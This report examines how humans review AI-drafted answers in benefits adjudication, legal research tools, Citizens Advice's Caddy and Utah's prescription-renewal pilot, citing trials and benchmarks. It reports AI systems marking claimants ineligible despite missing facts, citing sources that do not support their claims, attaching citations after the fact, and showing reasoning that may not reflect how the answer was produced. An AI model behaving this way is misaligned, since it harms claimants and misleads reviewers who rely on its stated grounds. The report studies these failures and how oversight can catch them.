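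An agency that compared the model's drafts only with its past work would probably have bought the tool. But that result is less certain than it looks, because it comes from 90 comparisons, and a gap that large would appear about one time in ten if the quality staff had no real preference.

The adjudicators who worked without AI also did better than the old questionnaires, by at least as much, so something other than the tool must explain their results. They may have been better than the average adjudicator, since the state did not choose them at random. They had no backlog to clear, and the trial's software put each claim's details in one place. They also knew that researchers were studying them, which can make people more careful. All of this applied equally in the weeks with the tool, so comparing those weeks with the weeks without it isolates the tool's effect. The comparison showed no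 measurable improvement in average quality.

That comparison is also limited, because it shows what the tool adds for careful people with time to spare. Magesh and colleagues argue that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator under ideal conditions, so it could help an office that is overwhelmed or full of new staff. Their results suggest it is not quite that good, since the quality staff preferred the unaided adjudicators' drafts to the model's. The model's drafts could still be better than what a rushed office sends out. But a rushed adjudicator would probably also edit them less, and the drafts matched unaided work only after editing.

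Some evidence suggests that the tool helps weaker staff. Two adjudicators said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. The quality staff rated the pair's drafts below their colleagues' when the drafts were written without the tool, but not when they were written with it. Two people are too few to base a policy on, especially as the researchers grouped them by their own survey answers.

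Nevada says its decisions are faster and more consistent, but it is comparing the new process with the old one, a weakness that Colorado's trial exposed. DETR could run a similar trial by letting each referee use the tool in alternate weeks, then asking other referees to judge the rulings without knowing which had started as AI drafts. It should also time the full review. DETR would still need to find out whether the rulings were right. Colorado's trial did not attempt this; it scored questionnaires and did not follow claims through to a decision.

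### Decisions on missing facts

Colorado's adjudicators sent follow-up questions for 87% of the claims in the trial, whether or not they had the tool, so they usually did not think they knew enough to decide. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems recognise when they have too little information to decide.

Researchers wrote 250 questions about Colorado unemployment law, using the state's training materials for adjudicators. In 56% of the questions, they left out one to four facts needed for a decision, so the right response was to ask for more information. Four AI systems received the relevant law and official guidance with each question. The systems were right 84% to 90% of the time when the facts were complete, but when facts were missing, they withheld a decision in only 15% of cases on average.

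Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none of the cases contained a disqualifying fact. In a real office, a claimant could lose benefits because nobody had asked for the missing facts.

The instructions partly explain this result. Afane and colleagues first told the systems to "provide clear determination" and did not mention that they could wait. They then told three of the systems to withhold a decision when critical facts were missing, and gave them other guidance on how to decide claims.

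| System | Complete facts: right decision | Missing facts: held back | Complete facts, new instructions | Missing facts, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |

GPT-5.2 became much better at recognising gaps but worse at deciding cases that had none. An office that used it this way would make fewer premature decisions and send more needless questions. Newer models may do both better, but an office would have to test that on the kind of claim it handles.

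A reviewer may not notice when a draft has skipped over a gap in the facts. In one of the paper's examples, an employer permanently cuts a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour, and the worker quits within a week. The usual local rate is $32 to $38. A draft could describe the cut accurately, note that the new pay is well below the local rate, and conclude that the worker is eligible. But under Colorado law, eligibility also depends on whether the worker objected to the new pay, and the facts don't settle that. Someone who reads only the draft will find no false sentence to question. To notice the omission, they have to know all the requirements and check which ones the draft leaves out, just as the physicians had to work out what was missing from a reply about a sick child.

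Afane and colleagues cite the first Allegheny study to argue that people can override wrong outputs only when a system clearly signals its uncertainty. But the Allegheny tool gave no sign of doubt about its scores, and the hotline staff were helped by having the caller's account and the family's records. An adjudicator who reads the claim before the draft would have a similar advantage. A Nevada referee has it too, but only for what came up at the hearing. If nobody asked whether the worker objected, the referee can't recall an answer from the testimony and may not notice that the question was never asked.

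The paper's remedy is to make the system work through a checklist before it decides. The system first lists what the law and guidance require. It then looks for each requirement in the facts, and either quotes the passage that satisfies it or marks it as unaddressed. Finally, it reviews those findings and issues a decision only if nothing essential is missing. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this method was right 89% of the time on both complete and incomplete cases. When the researchers merged the final review into the step before it, the system withheld a decision in only 70% of incomplete cases.

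If 870 of 1,000 new claims lacked a necessary fact, a system that withheld a ruling on 15% of them would decide about 740 too early, while one that withheld a ruling on 89% would decide about 96 too early. The true number of incomplete claims is probably lower, because adjudicators may send unnecessary questions. Real claims also contain vague answers and conflicting accounts, whereas the test questions simply leave out a fact.

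The checklist may be more useful to a reviewer than the decision. An adjudicator could check each requirement against the quoted passage and turn each gap into a question for the claimant or the employer, the task Colorado's tool was built for. But if the system wrongly marks a requirement as satisfied and puts a plausible quotation beside it, the adjudicator may be less likely to look further. Afane and colleagues tested the method without human reviewers, so it is unknown how often that would happen.

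## Legal research tools: what citations and stated reasons let a reader verify

The checklist for unemployment claims put a quoted passage beside each legal requirement, so a reviewer had specific text to read. Commercial tools for lawyers have offered something similar since late 2023. A lawyer types a question and receives a written answer with links to cases and statutes. The lawyer can open the links to check the answer, sometimes quickly, but can only check the parts that have links this way.

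### From a question to a cited answer

A retrieval-based tool works in two main steps. In the retrieval step, software typically converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with similar lists for the stored documents, and picks the closest few. In the generation step, a language model uses the question and those documents to write an answer, usually with citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to an open-book exam. If a model without documents is asked for the year of an obscure court decision, it can rely only on its training and may give a realistic but wrong year. A retrieval-based tool looks up the case and gives the model its record.

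Retrieval can miss the right document or return one that only looks similar. This is a particular risk in law, because a passage with the right words may come from another state or from a case that a higher court has since overruled. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It returned a real case by a different judge, possibly because the plaintiff was named William Luther.

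A model can make mistakes even when it has the right documents. It may misread a case, for example by presenting one side's argument as the court's ruling. It may also cite a source that does not support its claim, or one that does not exist. The table shows how much a reader can discover about these errors from the link.

| What went wrong | What the reader finds on opening the link |
|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A dead link or an unrelated page |
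| The source is about something else | A mismatch that a quick look usually reveals |
| The model misread the source | A mismatch, if the reader finds and understands the passage |
| A later case or law has replaced the source | Possibly nothing wrong, unless the reader checks what happened later |
| The tool never retrieved the authority that matters | Nothing, because there is no link to it |

Software can catch most dead links before a person sees them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten general-purpose AI systems cited. Between 5% and 18% did not open, depending on the system. Between 3% and 13% also had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. When the researchers gave three newer models a program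 that tests links, the share of dead links fell below 1%. The program does not test whether a working page supports the claim.

A link checker can't detect that a tool failed to retrieve a relevant authority. Suppose a tool says that a tenant must give 60 days' notice and cites a statute that sets that period, but misses a later appeal decision that made an exception for tenants like this one. The advice is wrong even though the link works and the quotation is accurate.

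### Stanford's 2024 test

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools between March and May 2024. LexisNexis was then advertising "hallucination-free" linked citations. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. They registered the questions before running the test, so they could not select the ones that made the tools look bad.

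Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers with valid sources to 65% of the questions and hallucinated on just over one in six. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on about 42% and hallucinated on a third. Ask Practical Law AI, from Westlaw's parent company Thomson Reuters, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but it failed to answer, or gave no source for its main claims, on more than 60% of the questions. GPT-4, given no legal documents, hallucinated more often than any of the three.

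LexisNexis's slogan was defensible only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Most of the errors in these answers were about the contents of those documents. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. It also presented a defendant company's announcement as the court's finding in a case about the virtual world Second Life. A lawyer who opened that case would find the sentence there, almost word for word, and would have to read the surrounding text to see whose position it described.

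Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases, so readers had no link to open. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw's database had flagged as overruled. If so, a feature meant to keep bad cases out of the citations also removed the citation that would have shown readers the claim was wrong.

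Checking these answers thoroughly was slow and not always conclusive. Each claim and citation needs its own check, and Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. When a second grader independently assessed 48 of the answers, the verdict matched the first grader's 85% of the time, and a busy lawyer would probably do no better.

The 2024 scores are out of date because the companies have since changed their products. But *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test of general-purpose search tools, found that they still often cited real pages for claims those pages don't contain. The researchers collected answers from ten models to 11,200 questions from online forums and had a language model compare 761,495 citations with the cited pages. About 31% of the citations distorted the page, and 27% relied on an unsuitable kind of source, such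 as a personal blog for a medical question.

The models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8% of the time but distorted 42% of the sources it used, while a Claude Haiku model chose unsuitable sources 30% of the time but distorted only 12%. A reader who judged citations by how official the website looked would therefore have trusted GPT-5, which distorted its sources more often. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, though it agreed well with human graders on samples of 200.

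### Fifty-state surveys and a flawed answer key

Lawyers often need to know which states have a particular rule. Attorneys at the US Department of Labor, for example, spend more than six months compiling a survey of state unemployment law. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions based on that survey. One type of question was whether a state may recover food-stamp debts by deducting them from unemployment benefits.

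Researchers tested the survey tools sold by Westlaw and LexisNexis, and STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build. STARA splits up each state's statutory code while keeping track of definitions and cross-references. It narrows the search with keyword filters, then uses a language model to classify which provisions are relevant.

STARA answered 83% of the questions correctly, Lexis+ AI 64% and Westlaw AI 58%. Random guessing would score about 50%. For a lawyer who plans to check the results, overall accuracy matters less than the kind of error. The next table converts the published rates into counts per 100 provisions in the attorneys' survey, assuming that the lawyer checks every "yes" correctly and accepts every "no".

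| Tool | Provisions found | False reports | "Yes" answers to check | Provisions still missing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 91 | 91 | 182 | 9 |
| Lexis+ AI | 29 | 13 | 42 | 71 |
| STARA | 87 | 27 | 114 | 13 |

Lexis+ AI had a higher accuracy score than Westlaw AI, but a lawyer who checked its reports perfectly would still end up with fewer than a third of the provisions. With Westlaw AI, the lawyer would end up with nearly all of them but would have to make more than four times as many checks. This is partly because Westlaw AI answered "yes" to almost everything. On one question, it named 49 states when the attorneys had listed 38. Checking such a list is almost the same as doing the whole survey by hand, except that the lawyer has a citation to start from.

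Many of the false reports were easy to spot. On food-stamp debts, Westlaw AI wrongly named 20 states, in some cases because it cited laws about deductions for child support. STARA's errors could be subtler. It cited a Michigan law that lets the unemployment agency share information with the food-stamp programme but does not let it deduct anything. It also reported a Michigan method of calculating benefits that is still printed in the code but applies only to claims from before October 2000. A reader who confirmed the quotation but overlooked the date would have accepted the error.

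Checking a "no" is much harder. STARA missed 69 provisions, so it cited no passages from them for a reader to check. Afane and colleagues trace many of these misses to the keyword filters, which discarded laws with unusual wording before the language model could assess them. Other rules were in regulations, which STARA did not search. To find either kind, a lawyer would have to search again with different words or in different documents, which could take almost as much work as the original research.

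Asking again in a different way may expose some omissions. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all 50, it changed 12 of 24 answers, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. A lawyer who got two different answers would know to look further. Westlaw AI answered "yes" to all 24 questions both times, though the right answer to seven was "no", so consistency is not evidence that an answer is right.

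The attorneys had made mistakes too. Afane and colleagues reviewed all 181 cases in which STARA apparently reported a provision that did not exist. In 135 of them, the provision was real and the attorneys had left it out. For example, the survey said California forgives benefit overpayments only for financial hardship, but the statute also allows forgiveness when repayment would be against "equity and good conscience". The published figures imply that the attorneys missed about one in six of the provisions that they or STARA found.

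Counting those 135 answers as correct raises STARA's accuracy to 92%. That figure isn't comparable with the commercial tools' scores, which the researchers did not correct in the same way. A full correction could raise or lower those scores. In a sample covering three questions, three of Lexis+ AI's eight apparent false reports were right, as were five of Westlaw AI's 47. But a tool that had agreed with the attorneys' mistaken "no" would lose a point. Westlaw AI was also at a disadvantage because it accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to leave out background that they gave the other tools.

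The 92% may also be slightly too high. The researchers did not recheck questions that both STARA and the attorneys had answered "no", so if both missed a provision, their "no" still counts as correct. The researchers could find the attorneys' omissions because STARA had cited the missed provisions, but without a citation, an omission was as hard for them to find as for any other reader.

### Two court orders that skipped review

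In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders containing errors that AI tools had introduced. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, described the New Jersey order in a letter to Judge Julien Neals. The order attributed two statements to the defendants that they said they had never made, quoted words that did not appear in the court decisions it cited, and stated that courts had refused to dismiss cases that they had dismissed. The Mississippi order, by Judge Henry Wingate, referred to parties, allegations and quotations unconnected to the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025).

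By the judges' own accounts, these drafts did not go through the usual review, which involves several rounds and software that checks citations. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy, and that an early draft went onto the public docket by mistake. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a retrieval-based tool, to help with drafting, and that an early draft had likewise gone out.

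The two orders show that a court can have a review procedure and still issue an unreviewed order. They are therefore not evidence of how many errors a careful reviewer catches. The share of orders that went through review would also be a useful measure, and much easier to obtain than a catch rate.

In both cases, the parties found the errors. The Mississippi defendants asked for a correction, and the court replaced the order three days after issuing it. In New Jersey, defence lawyers wrote to the court 22 days after the order. Defendants don't need to open a source to recognise a statement they never made, and their lawyers had good reason to read the cited cases. A person without a lawyer could recognise an invented statement but might not notice an invented precedent.

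Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and staff must attach a printed copy of every case the draft cites. Staff will discover an invented case as soon as they try to print it, and reviewers can easily check quotations against the printouts. Someone still has to read the case to catch a misstated outcome, and the printouts won't include a relevant case that the draft omits. Neals put in writing his ban on using generative AI for legal research and drafting, and he strengthened his review procedure.

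### Correct citations and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the source supports the statement attached to it. It is faithful if the source influenced the answer, rather than being added afterwards. Suppose a claimant asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal. The model learned the figure of 30 days in training and would give that answer regardless of which documents it received, but it cites a page of the state's handbook that also says 30 days. That citation is correct but unfaithful. A citation can also be faithful but incorrect, as it would be if the model took its answer from the handbook but confused the employer's deadline with the claimant's.

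Some systems write the answer first and then search for sources, so their citations don't show what the answer was based on. Others give the model the documents first and have it write the answer and the citations together. Those citations may show what the answer was based on, but the reader can't tell, because the answer and the link look the same either way.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) found in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that up to 57% of citations were attached after the fact. The figure comes from tests of one model, Cohere's Command R+, on questions that Wikipedia can answer. The model first answered each question with citations. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. Because the added phrase was not evidence for anything,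 they took a citation to that document as a sign that the model was matching words.

The result depended on which document received the phrase. When the model repeated the phrase in its answer, it cited that document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had previously judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else.

The 57% is therefore how often a planted phrase led to a citation under the most favourable conditions, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. It may also overstate word-matching somewhat, because a relevant document might already have contained some support for the answer. The experiment shows that a matching phrase can be enough to produce a citation, but it did not measure how often this happens in ordinary use or in legal tools.

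van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it each question twice, once with a sentence containing the answer (such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant sentence. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured how much its tendency to add a citation changed.

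One strong influence on the model's citations was whether the same name, such as Uganda, appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal state at the point where it produced the answer was not among the most decisive influences. When the researchers strengthened the parts of the model involved in citing, it added more than 90% of the citations it had missed, and the accuracy of its answers barely changed. They conclude that citing can run alongside answering as a partly independent process. Larger models answering legal questions may work differently.

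### When faithfulness matters

If a lawyer opens the cited case, finds that it supports the claim and confirms that no later case has overruled it, the lawyer has good grounds for the claim, whether or not the case influenced the model. Someone who only needs to know whether a particular claim is true should therefore care about correctness first, and can check it without access to the model.

Faithfulness matters more to a reader who doesn't open the link but assumes from it that the answer came from an official source. If the citation is unfaithful, the answer may have come from anything in the training data, and the link makes it seem more authoritative than it is.

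Whether a chatbot took its answer from the page it cites also matters to an office that wants to predict future answers. Suppose the state shortens the appeal deadline from 30 days to 15 and the office updates its handbook. A chatbot that takes its answer from the handbook will give 15 days, but one that relies on its training may still give 30 and cite the updated page. Before the change, both would have passed a citation check. To tell them apart in advance, the office could alter the deadline in a test copy of the handbook and see whether the answer changes.

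Unfaithful citations could also make omissions of contrary cases more likely. A system that settles on an answer and then looks for support will tend to find documents that agree with that answer. A lawyer also needs the cases that go the other way, because the opposing side will cite them. So how a tool chose its citations can matter even to a reader who only wants to know whether one claim is true but has no time to search for contrary authority.

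### Whether people open the sources

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to type ten questions each. A chatbot answered in up to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations. Some participants received links that a search engine found for the answer, and others received random links from other people's questions. Participants then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

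Participants who saw citations moved the mouse over a link, which displayed its web address, for 9.8% of the 1,976 answers that had citations. The researchers call this checking, but hovering shows only where a link leads, and they do not report how often anyone read a page. Among participants with one citation per answer, 25% displayed an address at least once, compared with 58% of those with five. More links may have made participants more curious, or made accidental hovering more likely.

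Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. The evidence is weak for the claim in the paper's abstract that even random citations raised trust. In the main analysis, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but this effect was 0.27 points smaller when they were random. Trust was therefore only about 0.1 points higher with a random citation than with none, and the paper reports no direct test of whether this difference could be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that citations raised trust a little and that random ones raised it less, if at all.

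People who looked at a web address tended to trust the answer less. They may already have had doubts when they looked, so this does not show that checking lowers trust. Participants who looked at a random link did not become measurably less trusting of later answers, perhaps because a web address often gives little indication of what is on the page and they did not recognise the link as irrelevant.

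None of the citations in this experiment was faithful, because the chatbot wrote its answer first and even the relevant links came from a search made afterwards. The citations still increased trust slightly.

Lawyers have much more reason to check than people paid two dollars to ask a chatbot questions. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT invented. But although lawyers have a professional duty to check, doing so uses up time the tool is supposed to save. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people, mostly researchers and students, spent about 15 minutes with a retrieval-based tool for literature reviews. The tool required their approval at several points, yet 35% afterwards reported high trust in its summaries without further checking. Those who expected to save more time tended to report more trust. The study relied on self-reports and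 did not observe whether people checked, so it is only weak evidence that requiring approval doesn't make people read what they approve.

### Watching the model reason

Some AI tools display the model's reasoning as it works, so a reader can follow it before the answer is finished. This reasoning is more text from the same model, and it may not describe what produced the answer. Reading it therefore may not overcome the limits of after-the-fact review.

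van Dort and Heuss cite earlier research in which a model's stated reasons did not match the process behind its output. Wallat and colleagues cite work showing that models depend heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks, while in others they mostly write it to fit an answer they would have given anyway. A display might read "I checked the statute and found no exception", when the model would have given the same answer without the statute. The problem is the same as with an unfaithful citation, except that the reader has no link to test it against.

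Displayed reasoning can still help a reader find errors, because each step is a claim that someone can check. Suppose one step is that a statute has no exception for part-time workers. A lawyer who reads the statute and finds an exception knows the step is wrong, whether or not the tool used it to reach its answer. If the lawyer finds none, the step could still be wrong, because the exception may be in a document the tool never retrieved.

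As in the maze experiments, whether people catch more errors this way probably depends on how much easier the explanation is to check than the task itself. A page of legal reasoning is rarely easy to check, and reading it takes time the lawyer could spend on the cited case. A long chain of plausible steps may also persuade the reader of a wrong answer.

A search log would be more dependable than the model's own account of its search, because ordinary software can record the words a tool searched for, the collections it covered and the documents it discarded without relying on the model. A log of STARA's keyword filters, for instance, would show which phrases a law had to contain before the language model assessed it. A lawyer who knew that one state words the rule differently could see that the filter would have excluded that state's law, and search for that wording. But the lawyer would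 have to know about the different wording already, because nothing in the log would show that it was missing.

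## Citizens Advice's Caddy: checking every answer, some answers or a sample

Citizens Advice is a network of independent charities that advise people in England and Wales on benefits, debt and housing. Its AI assistant, Caddy, drafts answers to advisers' questions. In the original design, a supervisor had to approve each draft before the adviser could see it, whereas a lawyer who uses a research tool usually checks its answers alone. Citizens Advice has since looked for ways to check fewer answers. How safe this is depends on which answers it still checks and when it checks them.

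### One question through Caddy

Suppose a client phones to ask whether she will lose help with her rent if her adult son moves in. The adviser, who may be a trainee, types the question into the office's chat software. According to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, Caddy then searches GOV.UK and the charity's guidance and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any comments and presses thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the adviser receives the answer and the comments and explains them to the client, who never deals with Caddy directly. After a thumbs down, the adviser sees only the comments, according to *Introducing Caddy*, a guide from the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), the government team that developed Caddy with the charity.

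The supervisor knows the subject and can open the sources, which the food-benefit caseworkers in Los Angeles could not. But the supervisor hasn't spoken to the client, so if the adviser forgot to mention that the son is a student, the supervisor may approve an answer that fits the question as written but is wrong for the family. Similarly, the physicians who read clinic notes in Kano could not see what a health worker had failed to ask.

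Vague and incomplete questions caused problems in the pilot, and the team planned to have Caddy ask follow-up questions. Caddy's two sources also had gaps, especially in specialised welfare and debt cases, and a supervisor could not find a missing rule by following the draft's links.

### What the 80% measures

i.AI and the charity tested Caddy in a randomised trial that began in six local offices. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* gives results from more than 1,000 calls. Supervisors could pass on 80% of the drafts without revision, usually within four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as those without it to say they felt confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

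The 80% measures how often supervisors approved Caddy's drafts, though Stanford Law School's account describes it as accuracy (Caddy "provided correct answers 8 out of 10 times"). A supervisor can approve a wrong draft, or revise a correct one because it is too long or leaves out something useful. Very different tools could therefore have the same approval rate, as these two invented cases show.

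| Per 1,000 drafts | Accurate tool, strict supervisors | Weaker tool, lenient supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | 950 | 700 |
| Correct and approved | 790 | 660 |
| Wrong but approved | 10 | 140 |
| Total approved | 800 | 800 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 53% |

In the second case, 14 times as many wrong answers reach advisers. The charity could find out which case is closer to the truth by having a second supervisor answer a random sample of the questions without seeing Caddy's draft or the first supervisor's verdict. Neither i.AI nor the charity appears to have published such a check.

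The advisers' confidence doesn't settle the question either, since the caseworkers in Los Angeles were confident in both good and bad chatbots. i.AI has since reported a 90% approval rating from advisers, but that measures their opinion of the tool.

### Pressure to check less

Citizens Advice is short of supervisors. Before Caddy, trainees took difficult questions to a supervisor by chat, and the questions piled up as demand grew. Caddy shortened the wait for a reply from about ten minutes to four minutes, but every reply still needed a supervisor.

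If all four minutes were supervisor time, checking 2,000 answers a week would take 133 hours, the work of between three and four full-time staff. The real figure must be lower, because the four minutes also include drafting and waiting. Even so, time spent approving correct drafts can't be spent on other clients. In a 2026 survey of members of AdviceUK, another network of advice organisations, half of those that responded had turned clients away in the past year for lack of capacity (AdviceUK, *Trusted Advice When It Matters*, 2026).

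By March 2025 the charity was considering two ways to reduce the load. One was to let experienced advisers approve Caddy's answers themselves, which some had requested for low-risk cases. An adviser who has spoken to the client may notice that an answer doesn't fit when a supervisor might miss it. But the adviser also framed the question and has a client waiting on the phone, and nobody else would check the answer if the adviser had misunderstood the problem.

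The other idea was a bank of vetted answers, which the team described as "100% accurate" and which advisers could use without review. It might eventually support a chatbot that answers clients' basic questions directly. A bank makes good use of experts' time, because they can spend an hour on an answer that advisers will use hundreds of times. But when a rule changes, the vetted answer becomes wrong for everyone who receives it. A person or software also has to decide whether a new question matches a stored one. For example, an answer about adult children may be accurate in general but wrong for a client whose son is a student.

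In the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations' *Building Caddy*, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice called the supervisor "a crucial safeguard" and confirmed plans to automate "consistently correct responses". He also said Caddy met the accreditation rules for immigration advice because a human supervisor validated every response. An office that stopped checking answers to immigration questions would need another way to meet those rules.

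### The rule in 2026

Official descriptions of Caddy conflict. A government page titled *Caddy*, still online in July 2026, states that advisers and supervisors always review the content before use, but i.AI's *Frontline services*, online at the same time, states that Caddy "routes responses for human checks when needed".

The second description is probably the current one, because it mentions more than 40 offices, with over 70 on a waiting list, while the first mentions only six, the number in the original trial. i.AI kept the "when needed" wording in the September 2026 version of *Building better frontline services*. That version calls Keir Starmer a former prime minister, so the page has been edited recently. Supervisors therefore probably check only some answers now.

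i.AI does not appear to have published what makes a check necessary, who decides, or what share of answers goes to a supervisor. "When needed" could even be a loose description of the old rule. An office that joins the scheme should ask, because a rule that sends every question about eviction to a supervisor is very different from one that relies on the adviser to feel unsure.

### Three ways to spend a supervisor's time

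Suppose a service gives 2,000 answers a week, of which 60 (3%) are wrong, and its reviewers recognise and correct 60% of the errors they see. They could check every answer before it goes to the client, check only the answers that look risky, or check a random sample afterwards. The table's figures for the second option are based on software flagging 400 answers, including 40 of the 60 wrong ones.

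| Scheme | Checks a week | Wrong answers among those checked | Corrected before use | Wrong answers that reach clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every answer | 2,000 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Approve flagged answers | 400 | 40 | 24 | 36 |
| Check a random sample later | 100 | 3 on average | 0 | 60 |

Approving every answer gives each client some protection before she acts on the advice. Approving only flagged answers protects the clients whose questions looked risky. Checking a sample later does almost nothing for the individual client, because there is only a one in 20 chance that anyone will look at her answer, and by then a deadline may have passed. It can help future clients if the service uses the findings to fix the tool.

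Checking only the flagged answers is efficient as long as the flags are good, and corrects one error for every 17 checks. Checking the other 1,600 answers would correct only 12 more errors, or one for every 133 checks. At four minutes per check, a supervisor would spend about nine hours for each error corrected. That is a lot of time to spend correcting a wrong phone number, but it is reasonable if the error could lead to a family losing its home.

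The table doesn't count correct answers that supervisors make wrong. If supervisors did this to more than about 1.9% of the correct answers, checking every answer would introduce more errors than it removed. They are less likely to do so than the online workers in Beck's experiment, because a supervisor who rejects a good draft can usually give a good answer instead. A false rejection probably mostly wastes time.

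### From full approval to sampling in Utah

Utah has planned similar stages for Doctronic's AI system, which renews existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews renewals soon after the system issues them. In the third, physicians check random samples, and the system must still pass complex cases to a physician. Each later phase can begin only if the system has proved safe in the one before.

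In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The department refused because a physician was still approving every renewal. This safeguard is a good reason not to worry much about the first phase, but that phase was always meant to be temporary, and the board was concerned that the system would authorise refills without the necessary oversight.

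The case for moving on will depend on how often the system and the physicians agree. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports with separate agreement rates for renewals the system accepted and those it denied. Separate rates are important because, if 95 of every 100 requests should be accepted, a system that accepted everything would agree with a perfect physician 95% of the time and still be wrong about every patient who should have been refused.

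Even separate rates have the same weakness as Caddy's 80% figure, because a physician who sees the system's decision first may agree with a mistake. About three months into the pilot, an update on the state's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the cases where clinicians disagreed with the system and rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". That analysis can't include mistakes that clinicians agreed with. The state considered it too early for firm conclusions.

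### How much a sample can show

If a share e of answers is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n answers contains no errors at all is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If 3% of answers are wrong, reviewers who recognise every error they see have a 22% chance of finding no errors in a sample of 50 and a 5% chance in a sample of 100. If they recognise only 60% of errors, they will mark 1.8% of answers as wrong, and the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 100 rises to 16%. In about one week in six, the service would then get a clean report despite giving 60 people wrong advice.

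Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: if a sample of n answers contains no errors, the true error rate is unlikely to be above 3/n. A rate of 3/n would produce an error-free sample only about 5% of the time. If 100 sampled answers contain no errors, the true rate could still be near 3%.

| Sample size | Chance of missing every error | Same, if reviewers recognise 60% | Highest likely error rate after a clean sample |
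|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 40% | 6% |
| 100 | 5% | 16% | 3% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 1% |

The last column again assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they recognise 60% of errors and find none in a sample of 100, the true error rate could still be nearly 5%, or about 100 wrong answers a week.

Finding errors doesn't give a precise rate either. Three errors in a sample of 100 suggest a rate of 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 8%. A service that found three errors one week and six the next would have little reason to think the tool had got worse.

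The size of the service hardly affects these figures. A sample of 100 is about as informative for 20,000 answers as for 2,000, so the share of answers that needs checking falls as Caddy spreads. But the sample measures only the average across the whole service. If 40 offices share a sample of 100, each contributes two or three answers, which is far too few to reveal a problem at one office.

Supervisors could check a small sample more thoroughly. Spending half an hour on each of 100 sampled answers would take 50 hours a week, well under half the time that approving every answer might take, at up to four minutes for a routine approval. They would then have time to search for rules that Caddy missed, which quick checks against the cited sources are worst at catching. Two supervisors could also grade some of the same answers to see how often they disagree.

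### Why targeted checks are not enough

A service that checks only risky answers can't calculate its overall error rate from those checks. In the example, reviewers who recognised every error would find 40 in the 400 flagged answers, a rate of 10%. That is above the true 3% because the software flagged the answers most likely to be wrong. Dividing the 40 errors by all 2,000 answers gives 2%, which is too low because it leaves out the errors in the other 1,600.

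Reviewers can estimate the missing number only by checking some of those 1,600 answers. Suppose they check a random 100 and find one error. That suggests about 16 errors among the 1,600. Adding the 40 already found makes 56, or 2.8% of all answers. The estimate is rough, since one error in 100 is compatible with an error rate above 5% among the 1,600.

Targeted checks can also mislead about trends in errors. If Parliament changes a rule and Caddy keeps giving the old one, the software may not flag those answers as risky. Reviewers would then find as many errors as before among the flagged answers, even though the total number of errors had risen. If they found fewer errors one month, that could mean that Caddy had improved or that the software had become worse at flagging risky answers.

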